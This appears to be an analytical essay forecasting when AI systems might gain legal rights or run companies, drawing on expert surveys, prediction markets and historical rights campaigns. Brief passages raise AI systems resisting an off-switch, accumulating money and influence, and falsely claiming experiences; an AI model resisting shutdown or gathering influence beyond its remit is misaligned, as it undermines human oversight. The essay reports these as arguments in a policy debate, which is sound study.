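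In December 2006 the British government released a set of papers that looked ahead to 2056. One of them, about 700 words long and written by the consultancy Outsights and the research company Ipsos MORI, dealt with robot rights. InformationWeek's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* said this would happen in about 50 years. But the sentence it quoted from the paper forecast only a possible demand for rights: if AI is achieved and widely deployed, "calls may be made for human rights to be extended to robots". The researchers stressed that their work was "horizon scanning" and not a prediction, according to Beard (2006), in *Robots have rights too*.

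The roboticist Alan Winfield (2007, *The Rights of Robot*) gives the paper's timescale as "21-50+ years" and its likelihood as one star out of three. Counted from 2006, that period starts in 2027 and runs past 2056. Slice of SciFi (2006) reported that the paper did not address how likely anyone was to develop a robot that would seek rights. Both accounts could be accurate if the star rating applied to calls for rights and not to the technology.

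The paper forecast a demand that people were already making. McNally and Inayatullah had published on the subject 18 years earlier, and the paper's only link was to a group called the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots. The paper's more dramatic suggestions, such as states having to give robots income support and housing, were for a date that has not yet arrived.

Winfield, by contrast, thought the chance of robots having human rights within 20 to 50 years was negligible, because robots were then at about the level of insects. He has been right so far, but his reason is weaker now. He thought machines that could discuss art, philosophy and mathematics were a remote prospect, and chatbots now discuss all three. His other argument, which has held up better, was that human rights are still far from universal more than 200 years after people first established them, so there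 is no reason to expect the emancipation of robots to be quick.

### What 67 experts expected in 2025

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) report the most detailed survey of expectations in this area. They define a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They told participants to consider only digital minds that can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human, so a program with very faint feelings would not count.

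Caviola and Saad recruited people through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and their own professional contacts, and also approached people who had written about consciousness and AI welfare. The 67 who took part in February and March 2025 included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four chose "no specific expertise". Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably contains too many people who already find digital minds plausible or important.

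The median participant put a 90% chance on digital minds being possible in principle and 73% on someone eventually creating one. The median chances that the first would exist by a given year were:

| By | Median chance |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

For the questions about society, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and describe the world ten years after its creation. About 50 people answered. The median participant expected 60% of citizens to believe that digital minds exist, 50% to believe they should have basic protection from harm, and 30% to believe they should also have civil rights such as self-ownership. One participant in ten expected a majority to support civil rights.

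Forecasters gave a median chance of 80% that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim to deserve legal protection, and 70% that as many would consistently claim to deserve civil rights, such as legal personhood or the vote. The forecasters disagreed most about whether the issue would become one of the five most contentious in American politics, to which they gave a median chance of 37.5%.

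The questionnaire items on protection and civil rights in *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* ask what proportion of citizens "will believe" that digital minds should have them, so none of these figures is the probability of a law. The 50% figure for protection is a share of the public in a future where digital minds already exist, and it would be a mistake to cite it as AI's chance of gaining legal protection. Some participants noted that people condemn factory farms but still buy the meat, so support for protecting digital minds might not lead to protection.

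### Why a forecast of consciousness is not a forecast of law

Elephants were conscious long before anyone went to court on their behalf, and American judges who accepted that an elephant named Happy was intelligent still ruled against her. AI systems would start from a similar position. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites research suggesting that even a sentient AI system would not qualify for basic protection under current law.

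Before a conscious machine leads to a new law, people have to believe that it is conscious, and then legislators have to act. The survey gives a 40% chance of a digital mind by 2040. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is then a 50% chance that most of the public comes to believe in it within ten years and, if they do, a 30% chance that a particular country responds with a law in that time. The chance of a law by this route is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%.

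The chance that AI gains legal standing can also be higher than the chance that it becomes conscious, since companies have legal personhood without feeling anything. A law passed out of sympathy requires only that enough people think the machine is conscious. The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey expected 14% of AI systems designed for human-like conversation to systematically and falsely claim to have experiences. In October 2025, Metaculus showed a 60% chance that Rob Long, a philosopher who studies AI consciousness, would believe before 2030 that a conscious AI exists. That is three times the chance the experts gave of a digital mind existing by then, though part of the difference comes from the survey's demanding definition of a digital mind.

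### A legal outlook for the next 20 years

Scholars of legal personhood have mostly been less willing to give numbers. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor separate the next 5 to 20 years from what comes later. They expect the European Union's debate on AI personhood to stay largely inactive in the coming years, because recent EU rules treat AI as a product and hold its makers and users responsible for it.

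Novelli and colleagues also think courts are unlikely to act without a statute. They cite legal scholar Nadia Banteka's study of American rulings about artificial entities, in which the most common condition for personhood was a basis in statute (45%), followed by the ability to sue and be sued (15%). The second condition is circular, since the right to sue normally follows from being a legal person, but it is still an obstacle for newcomers, who cannot meet it without already having that status. They suggest that AI systems might first have to exercise rights and fill social roles in practice for a long time, as companies did.

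Some writers consider a more distant future in which AI systems are connected directly to human brains. The law might then treat such a system as part of its user, who already has full rights, so the system would need no legal status of its own.

This outlook assumes that no major technological shift is near and that the debate can ignore human-level AI for now. That assumption looks weak in 2026, when an AI agent manages a shop in San Francisco and two governments have drafted laws for AI-run companies. The argument about courts holds up better, because a legislature would make the change in both jurisdictions.

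### Prices on prediction markets

In December 2024, 213 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse* gave a 22% chance of either happening anywhere in the United States before 2035. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 12% to 35%. By October 2025 the estimate had fallen from 22% to 15%. On Manifold, a question with the same wording stood at 36% in May 2026. News in the seven months between might explain some of that difference, but the two sites also attract different people.

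Few people trade on the longer-range questions, and some of the prices contradict each other. Traders on Manifold's *Will some AIs have a right to own property* gave a 30% chance of this happening in the United States before 2050. A few months later, five traders on another question put the chance of federal recognition of AI property rights before 2040 at 38%, even though a law that met the 2040 deadline would almost certainly meet the 2050 one too. Traders were more confident about protection from mistreatment, giving a 73% chance in Manifold's *Will at least some AIs receive legal protections against cruelty*. The six traders on Manifold's *When will US Supreme Court hear a case on AI legal personhood* expected a hearing in 2041, and gave only a 3% chance that it would happen in 2060 or later, or never.

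The busiest market was on whether an AI agent from Moltbook would sue a human by 28 February 2026. Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post, opened in late January, and the market soon followed on Polymarket, where people bet real money. The price of a "yes" bet rose from 19% to 45% within a day, according to *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You*, and MEXC's *Polymarket Gives 70% Odds That an AI Agent Will Sue a Human* reports that it reached 70%. Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* records 1,372 traders and $663,000 in trading.

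Polymarket's rule required only an official filing that named the agent as plaintiff. The court did not have to recognise the agent as a person. The neglected horse in Oregon would have met a similar test in 2018, when its rescuer sued in its name, but the horse lost. A 70% chance of a filing is therefore compatible with almost no chance of recognition.

| Event | Site | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
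|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets legal rights or protection from abuse anywhere in the US before 2035 | Metaculus | 22% | December 2024 | 213 |
| Same wording | Manifold | 36% | May 2026 | – |
| Some country recognises an AI as a "person" deserving some rights before 2029 | Manifold | 35% | May 2026 | – |
| Some country grants an AI legal personhood by the end of 2030 | Manifold | 22% | May 2026 | – |
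| Some country recognises AI or robots as non-human persons with rights by the end of 2055 | Manifold | 58% | May 2026 | – |
| Any US court rules that an AI is legally a person, even if a higher court reverses it | Manifold | 2053 | April 2025 | 15 |
| US Supreme Court agrees to hear a case on AI personhood or property rights | Manifold | 2041 | May 2026 | 6 |
| Federal law recognises AI property rights before 2040 | Manifold | 38% | December 2025 | 5 |
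| Some AI has a right to own property in the US before 2050 | Manifold | 30% | September 2025 | 25 |
| Federal or state law protects some AI from cruelty before 2050 | Manifold | 73% | May 2025 | 21 |
| A Moltbook agent is the named plaintiff in a US lawsuit against a human by 28 February 2026 | Polymarket | 70% | February 2026 | 1,372 |

There is little evidence of how accurate these forecasts are, because most of their deadlines are years away. In one exception, Metaculus asked forecasters what share of American adults in a 2021 survey would support legal rights for sentient robots or AI systems. The median estimate from 30 forecasters was 15%, but the result was 37%, well above the middle half of their estimates. This error about public opinion doesn't necessarily mean that forecasts about the law are wrong too.

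### "A matter of time" and "never"

Some confident predictions give no date. An Institute for Family Studies essay describes AI rights as "a matter of time" in some jurisdictions, though it also concedes that they are not "a foregone conclusion". As part of its evidence, it cites the European Parliament's interest in "electronic persons", an idea Parliament had abandoned by 2020.

The claim that AI will never gain legal standing usually appears as a rule, as in the state bans, or as a wish, as in Hoel and Aguirre's paper, rather than as a forecast of what future legislators will do. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points to a possible challenge to the bans. The states it studies exclude AI from legal personhood but treat embryos as people, and a common argument for embryos is that they have the potential to become people. Anyone who expects AI systems to develop human characteristics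 could make the same argument for AI.

The best factual case that AI will never gain legal standing comes from experts who hold that consciousness requires biology. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that experts are divided on this and seem unlikely to agree soon. If consciousness does require biology, the main moral argument for AI rights fails, but the practical arguments are unaffected.

No event can refute a forecast that AI will eventually gain legal recognition, or confirm a forecast that it never will. A deadline makes both sides' forecasts testable, since each probability of recognition by that date implies a probability of no recognition. For example, Manifold's 58% probability that some country will recognise AI by 2055 implies a 42% probability that none will.

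### The forecasts to test

These are the most precise and confident forecasts in each direction. The 35% is included because its deadline is so close.

| Direction | Forecast | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Some country recognises an AI as a "person" deserving some rights: 35% | Before 2029 | Manifold |
| Recognition | Robots have rights they can enforce in court: "strong possibility" | 2038 | McNally and Inayatullah |
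| Recognition | US federal or state law protects some AI from cruelty: 73% | Before 2050 | Manifold |
| No recognition | No country grants an AI legal personhood: 78% | End of 2030 | Manifold |
| No recognition | No AI rights or protection from abuse anywhere in the US: 85% | Before 2035 | Metaculus |
| No recognition | Robots do not have human rights: near certainty | 2027 to 2057 | Winfield |

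## What probabilities does the historical record give for AI?

Pooling the waiting times of earlier claimants gives a 35 to 60% chance that some jurisdiction will let AI run a company by 2030. The chance that an AI system will have a legal right of its own by then is closer to 10%. Both estimates are based on a few cases, and some reasonable changes to those cases change the estimates substantially.

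### Three targets

Metaculus settled its question *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood* as a "Yes", although no AI system gained a right. A useful forecasting question needs to be worded so that a symbolic vote cannot resolve it "Yes".

- **A, an AI-run company:** a state, province or country lets a company operate with an AI system in charge and no human manager. Humans may own the company or guarantee its debts.
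- **B, a first AI right:** any state, province or country gives an AI system a right that the system, or a guardian acting for it, can enforce in the system's own name.
- **C, a national AI right:** one of the G7 countries (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy) grants such a right throughout its territory.

Each target requires a law in force or a court ruling that survives appeal. Existing laws on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) do not count, because software that only follows fixed rules is not an AI system as defined here. Delaware's draft would meet target A but not B, since only the company's owner could sue. Argentina's bill would meet A only if its "responsible person" does not have to be a human who runs the company. The deadlines are the ends of 2030, 2035 and 2050, which are 4, 9 and 24 years away.

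### Choosing the cases

Each status enters the pool once, at its first recognition anywhere. Otherwise the women's vote would count five times and animal personhood only once. The pool excludes rivers and forests that won status one at a time, and reforms included earlier only for comparison. Where a case has several start dates, the main estimate uses the one that best fits the rule that a case starts with a published or organised demand for that specific status.

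The practical group's three successes are the limited liability company (LLC), the DAO and wives' property rights in Mississippi. Its three claims that are still pending are all about AI: the European Parliament's "electronic persons", Bayern's company with no members, and Delaware's company with an AI manager and one owner.

Seven of the eight claims in the moral group succeeded. The other, the demand for AI rights that began in 1988, is still pending. Some of the successes were small, notably the recognition of animals as sentient and the Canadian case.

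### An AI-run company

In the Kaplan–Meier tables, S is again the share of claims still waiting, n is the number waiting just before a recognition, and d is the number that succeed at that point.

| Years | What happened | n | d | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company with an AI manager, still waiting | – | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | LLC and DAO recognised | 5 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Wives' property recognised | 3 | 1 | 0.40 |
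| 9 | Electronic persons, still waiting | – | – | 0.40 |
| 12 | Company with no members, still waiting | – | – | 0.40 |

Delaware's proposal has waited one year and will have waited five by the end of 2030. S falls from 1 to 0.4 in that time, so the chance of recognition by then is 60%. The chance by 2035 is also 60%, because no practical claim in the group succeeded after its third year. The curve ends at 12 years, so it shows only that the chance by 2050 is at least 60%. It gives no estimate for Bayern's memberless company, which has already waited that long.

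The constant-rate method divides three recognitions by 29 years of waiting, which gives 10.3% a year. At that rate, the chance of recognition for AI is 35% by 2030, 63% by 2035 and 93% by 2050.

The two methods disagree about 2030 because practical claims have tended to succeed at once or not at all. Six cases are too few to show whether that pattern is real. The final S of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.22, so even the 60% could easily be 40% or 80%.

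### A first AI right

| Years | What happened | n | d | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Animals recognised as sentient | 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 12 | Women eligible for Canada's Senate | 7 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 21 | Women's vote | 6 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 22 | Animal personhood | 5 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 25 | Protection of animals from cruelty | 4 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 36 | Rights of nature | 3 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 38 | AI rights, still waiting | – | – | 0.250 |
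| 89 | Freedom from slavery | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The median wait was 22 years, compared with 3 for practical claims. The demand for AI rights is already 38 years old, so the only useful comparison is with claims that also went unrecognised for at least 38 years. There is just one, the abolition of slavery, which took 89 years. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability that AI gains a right before 2077 is therefore zero.

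That figure is unreliable because it comes from a single case and depends heavily on when AI's wait began. The table below repeats both calculations for five start dates. Others could reasonably start from Lehman-Wilzig's 1981 article or Solum's 1992 article, although neither demanded a legal status.

| Start of AI's wait | Years waited | Kaplan–Meier: 2030, 2035, 2050 | Constant rate: 2030, 2035, 2050 |
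|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, Putnam | 62 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 10%, 21%, 46% |
| 1981, Lehman-Wilzig | 45 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 10%, 22%, 49% |
| 1988, McNally and Inayatullah | 38 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 11%, 23%, 50% |
| 1992, Solum | 34 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 11%, 23%, 50% |
| 2017, European Parliament | 9 | 17%, 17%, 67% | 12%, 25%, 54% |

Moving the start of AI's wait from 1988 to 1992 raises the Kaplan–Meier chance of recognition for 2030 from zero to 50%, because AI would then be approaching the age at which nature's rights were recognised. The constant rate barely changes. With the 1988 start, it is seven recognitions in 249 years of waiting, or 2.8% a year.

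The constant rate is the better guide here, but only because the alternative is unusable: it treats AI's 38 years as one continuous campaign, when for most of that time hardly anyone was asking for recognition. The constant rate is still very uncertain because it rests on only seven recognitions. A standard 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from 1.1% to 5.8%, which gives a 24% to 76% probability of recognition by 2050.

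AI could also gain a right for practical reasons, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes. At the practical group's rate, the probability of this by 2030 would be 35%. That is too high, because all three successes in that group gave new powers to humans, and the one official proposal to give AI systems their own status for practical reasons, electronic personhood, failed.

### A national right in a G7 country

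For this target, the pool is limited to cases of national recognition, so it includes one G7 example of each moral status. Five succeeded: Canadian women's eligibility for the Senate (12 years), recognition of animals as sentient under the EU treaty that covered four G7 members (18), protection from cruelty in Britain (26), women's right to vote in the United States (72) and the abolition of slavery in the British colonies (145). Three have not yet succeeded: animal personhood (33 years so far), AI rights (38) and rights of nature (54).

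Five recognitions in 398 years is a rate of 1.3% a year. At that rate, the estimated chance of recognition is 5% by 2030, 11% by 2035 and 26% by 2050, about half the figures for a first right anywhere. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is again zero for all three dates, because no status in this pool gained recognition between its 26th year and its 72nd.

### How much do the choices matter?

These are all constant-rate figures.

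| Calculation | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-run company**, main estimate | 35% | 63% | 93% |
| Without the LLC (or without the DAO) | 26% | 50% | 84% |
| Without the memberless company | 54% | 83% | 99% |
| DAO recognised in 2021, wives' property in 1848 | 26% | 50% | 84% |
| Settled recognition instead of first | 9% | 19% | 42% |
| **First AI right**, main estimate | 11% | 23% | 50% |
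| Without slavery | 14% | 29% | 60% |
| Women's vote counted from 1790 | 9% | 19% | 43% |
| Without animal cruelty and sentience laws | 9% | 19% | 43% |
| **National AI right**, main estimate | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| Slavery counted from 1823 | 7% | 16% | 37% |
| Without animal cruelty and sentience laws | 3% | 7% | 18% |

Removing any other single case from the first two groups gives a result between the extremes shown. Using settled recognition for the AI-run company changes the result most. One American state might well allow such companies by 2030, but half of the states are unlikely to. Removing the cruelty and sentience laws makes sense for the other two targets, because those laws gave animals no right they could enforce. This lowers the chance of a first AI right by 2030 only from 11% to 9%.

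About a dozen hand-picked cases can't support a distinction between 9% and 11%. They can support a distinction between 10% and 50%.

### Which forecasts fit the record?

The comparison below applies each rate to the period between the forecast's date and its deadline. If McNally and Inayatullah's "strong possibility" had meant 60%, 42% would remain today, and the comparison uses that figure. For claims about the United States, the figure from the historical record is for a first right anywhere or for the whole G7, so it is, if anything, too high.

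| Forecast | Probability given | From the record |
|---|---|---|
| Some country recognises an AI as a "person" deserving some rights before 2029 | 35% | 7% |
| Some country grants an AI legal personhood by the end of 2030 | 22% | 12% |
| AI rights or protection from abuse anywhere in the US before 2035 | 22% | 25% |
| Robots have rights they can enforce in court by 2038 | 42% | 29% |
| US federal law recognises AI property rights before 2040 | 38% | 16% |
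| A US law protects some AI from cruelty before 2050 | 73% | 50% |
| Some country recognises AI or robots as persons with rights by the end of 2055 | 58% | 57% |

The 35% forecast is the hardest to reconcile with the historical record. It implies a chance of about 15% a year, which is five times the rate for moral claims and also higher than the rate for practical ones. Traders may have been allowing for a loose reading of "some rights". If they meant a right that an AI system could enforce, they need a strong reason to think AI is different from earlier cases.

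Manifold's 38% for federal property rights also needs a special reason to justify it, as does the forecast in Metaculus' *When will U.S. law recognize an artificial entity as a natural person?* (2023). Its 26 forecasters gave a median date of October 2050, with the middle half of their estimates between 2041 and 2067. That median implies an even chance of full natural personhood in the United States by then, which is high given that the historical record gives about 28% by 2050 for a much weaker right anywhere in the G7.

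Among the sceptical forecasts, those on Metaculus fit the record well. In December 2024 they implied a 78% chance that AI would have no rights or protection in the United States before 2035, and by October 2025 this had risen to 85%. The record would justify a higher figure than the 78% chance that no country will grant AI personhood by 2030. Winfield's near certainty that robots will lack human rights is reasonable for 2030, when even one enforceable right is unlikely, but harder to defend for 2057.

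These calculations don't support the Institute for Family Studies' view that AI rights are "a matter of time", even though a constant yearly rate eventually pushes the probability close to 100%. The method assumes that every claim eventually succeeds, so it would give the same result for any object.

### Reasons to expect faster recognition

**AI is improving quickly.** Horses and rivers did not become more capable while people campaigned for their rights. The published version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI expects artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, before 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it an even chance of arriving by 2030. If it arrives by these dates, it will exist for most of the period before the later deadlines.

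Better AI matters most for the AI-run company, which needs a competent manager. It matters less for AI rights. Happy the elephant did not lose her case for lack of ability, and although AI has improved enormously since 2022, the laws on AI personhood that American states have passed since then were all bans. It would be reasonable to raise the yearly rate for AI rights by about a quarter.

**AI systems, unlike animals, can plead for themselves.** The median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey gave an 88% chance that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim to have good or bad experiences. Some participants thought that fluent language would make these claims more persuasive than claims made on behalf of animals. People are already attached to systems that may feel nothing. Brakel describes a "Save 4o" campaign in early 2026 against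 OpenAI's decision to replace one of its models, and a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that more than a hundred people attended.

The weakness of this argument is that companies control what their systems say. Survey participants pointed out that developers could train AI systems not to ask for rights, to avoid regulation or public controversy. Systems that do ask may be copying human writing, which gives judges an easy reason to ignore them. Eloquence has not always helped humans either. Dred Scott's lawyers took his case to the US Supreme Court and lost. Pleading might raise the yearly rate for AI rights by a fifth, mainly by recruiting human supporters, but it makes no difference to the rate for the AI-run company.

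Businesses would profit from AI-run companies, which is a good reason to expect them. But the LLC and the DAO succeeded for the same reason, so the practical group's rate already reflects it. Raising the estimate further would count the profit motive twice.

The argument is much weaker for AI rights, because businesses can use AI without granting it rights. Chesterman notes that American law already upholds contracts made by software, under rules such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, without treating the software as a person. The law attributes the software's mistakes to whoever uses it, just as it holds writers to their own written errors. A company that can already trade through its AI system has little to gain from giving the system a right to own the proceeds.

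**Legal ideas spread online.** So far, bans on AI legal personality have spread, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found evidence that their supporters had coordinated across state lines. Copying can't bring forward the first recognition anywhere. It could shorten the wait in a G7 country after another country has acted, and Chesterman expects that other countries would probably accept an AI system's legal personality once one had granted it. There is no reason to adjust any of the estimates until a country does so.

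### Reasons to expect slower recognition

American legislators banned rights for AI before any AI system had gained them, whereas they banned rights for rivers only after some rivers and lakes had gained them. Fear of AI itself was part of the motive as early as 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces North Dakota's ban to worries that digital systems would replace human government.

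Almost all the experts interviewed for *Digital minds governance* opposed legislation on digital minds for now, and only one supported it. Legislators who want a ban therefore hear from few people who disagree.

Even so, bans in four states can't stop one of the other 46 or another country from being the first to recognise AI rights, so cutting the rate for AI rights by about a tenth seems enough. The bans are less of an obstacle to an AI-run company because, as AI Frontiers points out, the laws passed so far do not address whether a non-person may run a company. Some of the newer bills would close that gap by barring AI systems from corporate office.

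Every earlier claimant, including Happy the elephant and the Whanganui River, was easy to count. AI rights-holders would be hard to count because one system can run as thousands of copies. Caviola and Saad's participants listed further complications, such as copies that merge their memories, move between machines or lie dormant for months.

Suppose a law lets an AI system sue over a broken contract, and the system is running as 1,000 copies when a customer refuses to pay. A judge would have to decide whether the customer owes one claimant or a thousand, and whether a copy made the next morning gets a share. If the system had broken the contract instead, the judge would have to decide which copies should pay.

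Companies provide a partial answer. One person can register a hundred companies, but the law lists each separately and gives none a vote. A legislature could register AI systems in the same way and treat all copies of one system as a single person. AI Frontiers suggests banning AI systems from voting, or from holding bank accounts, instead of denying them every legal status.

A register works well for contracts but badly for moral claims. If each of the 1,000 copies could suffer, treating them as one person would ignore 999 of them. Treating them separately could require enormous resources. The median participant in the survey expected that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. By contrast, freeing Happy would have taken one elephant from one zoo, although judges also worried about the consequences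 for farms and laboratories.

Copying is therefore a strong argument against votes for AI, a moderate one against rights based on suffering and a weak one against a right to enforce contracts. Any of these rights except the vote could meet target B. Lowering the rate for AI rights by about a fifth accounts for these differences in the argument's strength.

**Humans might lose control.** Earlier claimants tended to wait longer when existing rights-holders had more to lose, and opponents of AI rights think humans could lose everything. Brakel quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, calling robot rights potentially "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that companies with no humans behind them could lobby politicians and sue people.

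Alexander and Simon reply that states would still have a duty to protect humans from AI. They say states could meet it with a reversible off-switch, which AI systems might resist less if they had rights. AI Frontiers adds that a powerful enough system might accumulate money and influence without any legal status.

These replies may be right, but legislators who act on them must accept a risk now in return for cooperation later, and refusing looks safer to anyone who doubts the theory. This is the strongest reason to expect AI to wait longer than the record suggests. It could justify cutting the rate for AI rights by 40%. It matters less for an AI-run company with a human owner, since a government can dissolve the company at any time.

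**Owners would resist.** Caviola and Saad's participants expected companies to produce most digital minds, with a median estimate of 65%, and some predicted that people who depend on AI labour would refuse to give it rights. A company that spent billions of dollars on a system would lose much of its investment if the system could keep its own earnings. Courts may not help either, since a 2021 survey of American rulings cited by Alexander and colleagues found little support among judges for extending legal personhood.

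The one sign of industry resistance to the bans is that TechNet, a technology trade group, testified against Ohio's bill in November 2025, according to the Ohio General Assembly. But a company can oppose a ban to keep its options open without wanting to free a product it owns.

The record already includes slave owners' resistance, which helps explain the longest wait in the pool. But the other six successes in the moral group took much less from owners, so the average understates the resistance that recognising AI would face. It is reasonable to cut the estimate by another fifth.

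### The adjusted estimates

The reasons to expect faster recognition of AI rights multiply the yearly rate by 1.5 (1.25 × 1.2), and the reasons to expect slower recognition multiply it by about 0.35 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8). Together they roughly halve it. These multipliers are judgements, and someone who thinks the fear of losing control is exaggerated could leave out the 0.6, which would bring the result close to the unadjusted historical rate.

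For the AI-run company, the special reasons to raise or lower the probability largely cancel out. The estimate for 2030 lies between the two methods' answers, 35% and 60%. Delaware has a finished draft, and Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that Argentina's governing party revived its own bill in August. But neither was law at last report, and Delaware's draft needs a three-fifths majority.

| Target | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
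|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run company | 50% (25–75%) | 65% (45–85%) | 90% (75–95%) |
| First AI right anywhere | 6% (2–10%) | 12% (5–25%) | 30% (15–50%) |
| National AI right in a G7 country | 3% (1–6%) | 6% (2–13%) | 15% (5–30%) |
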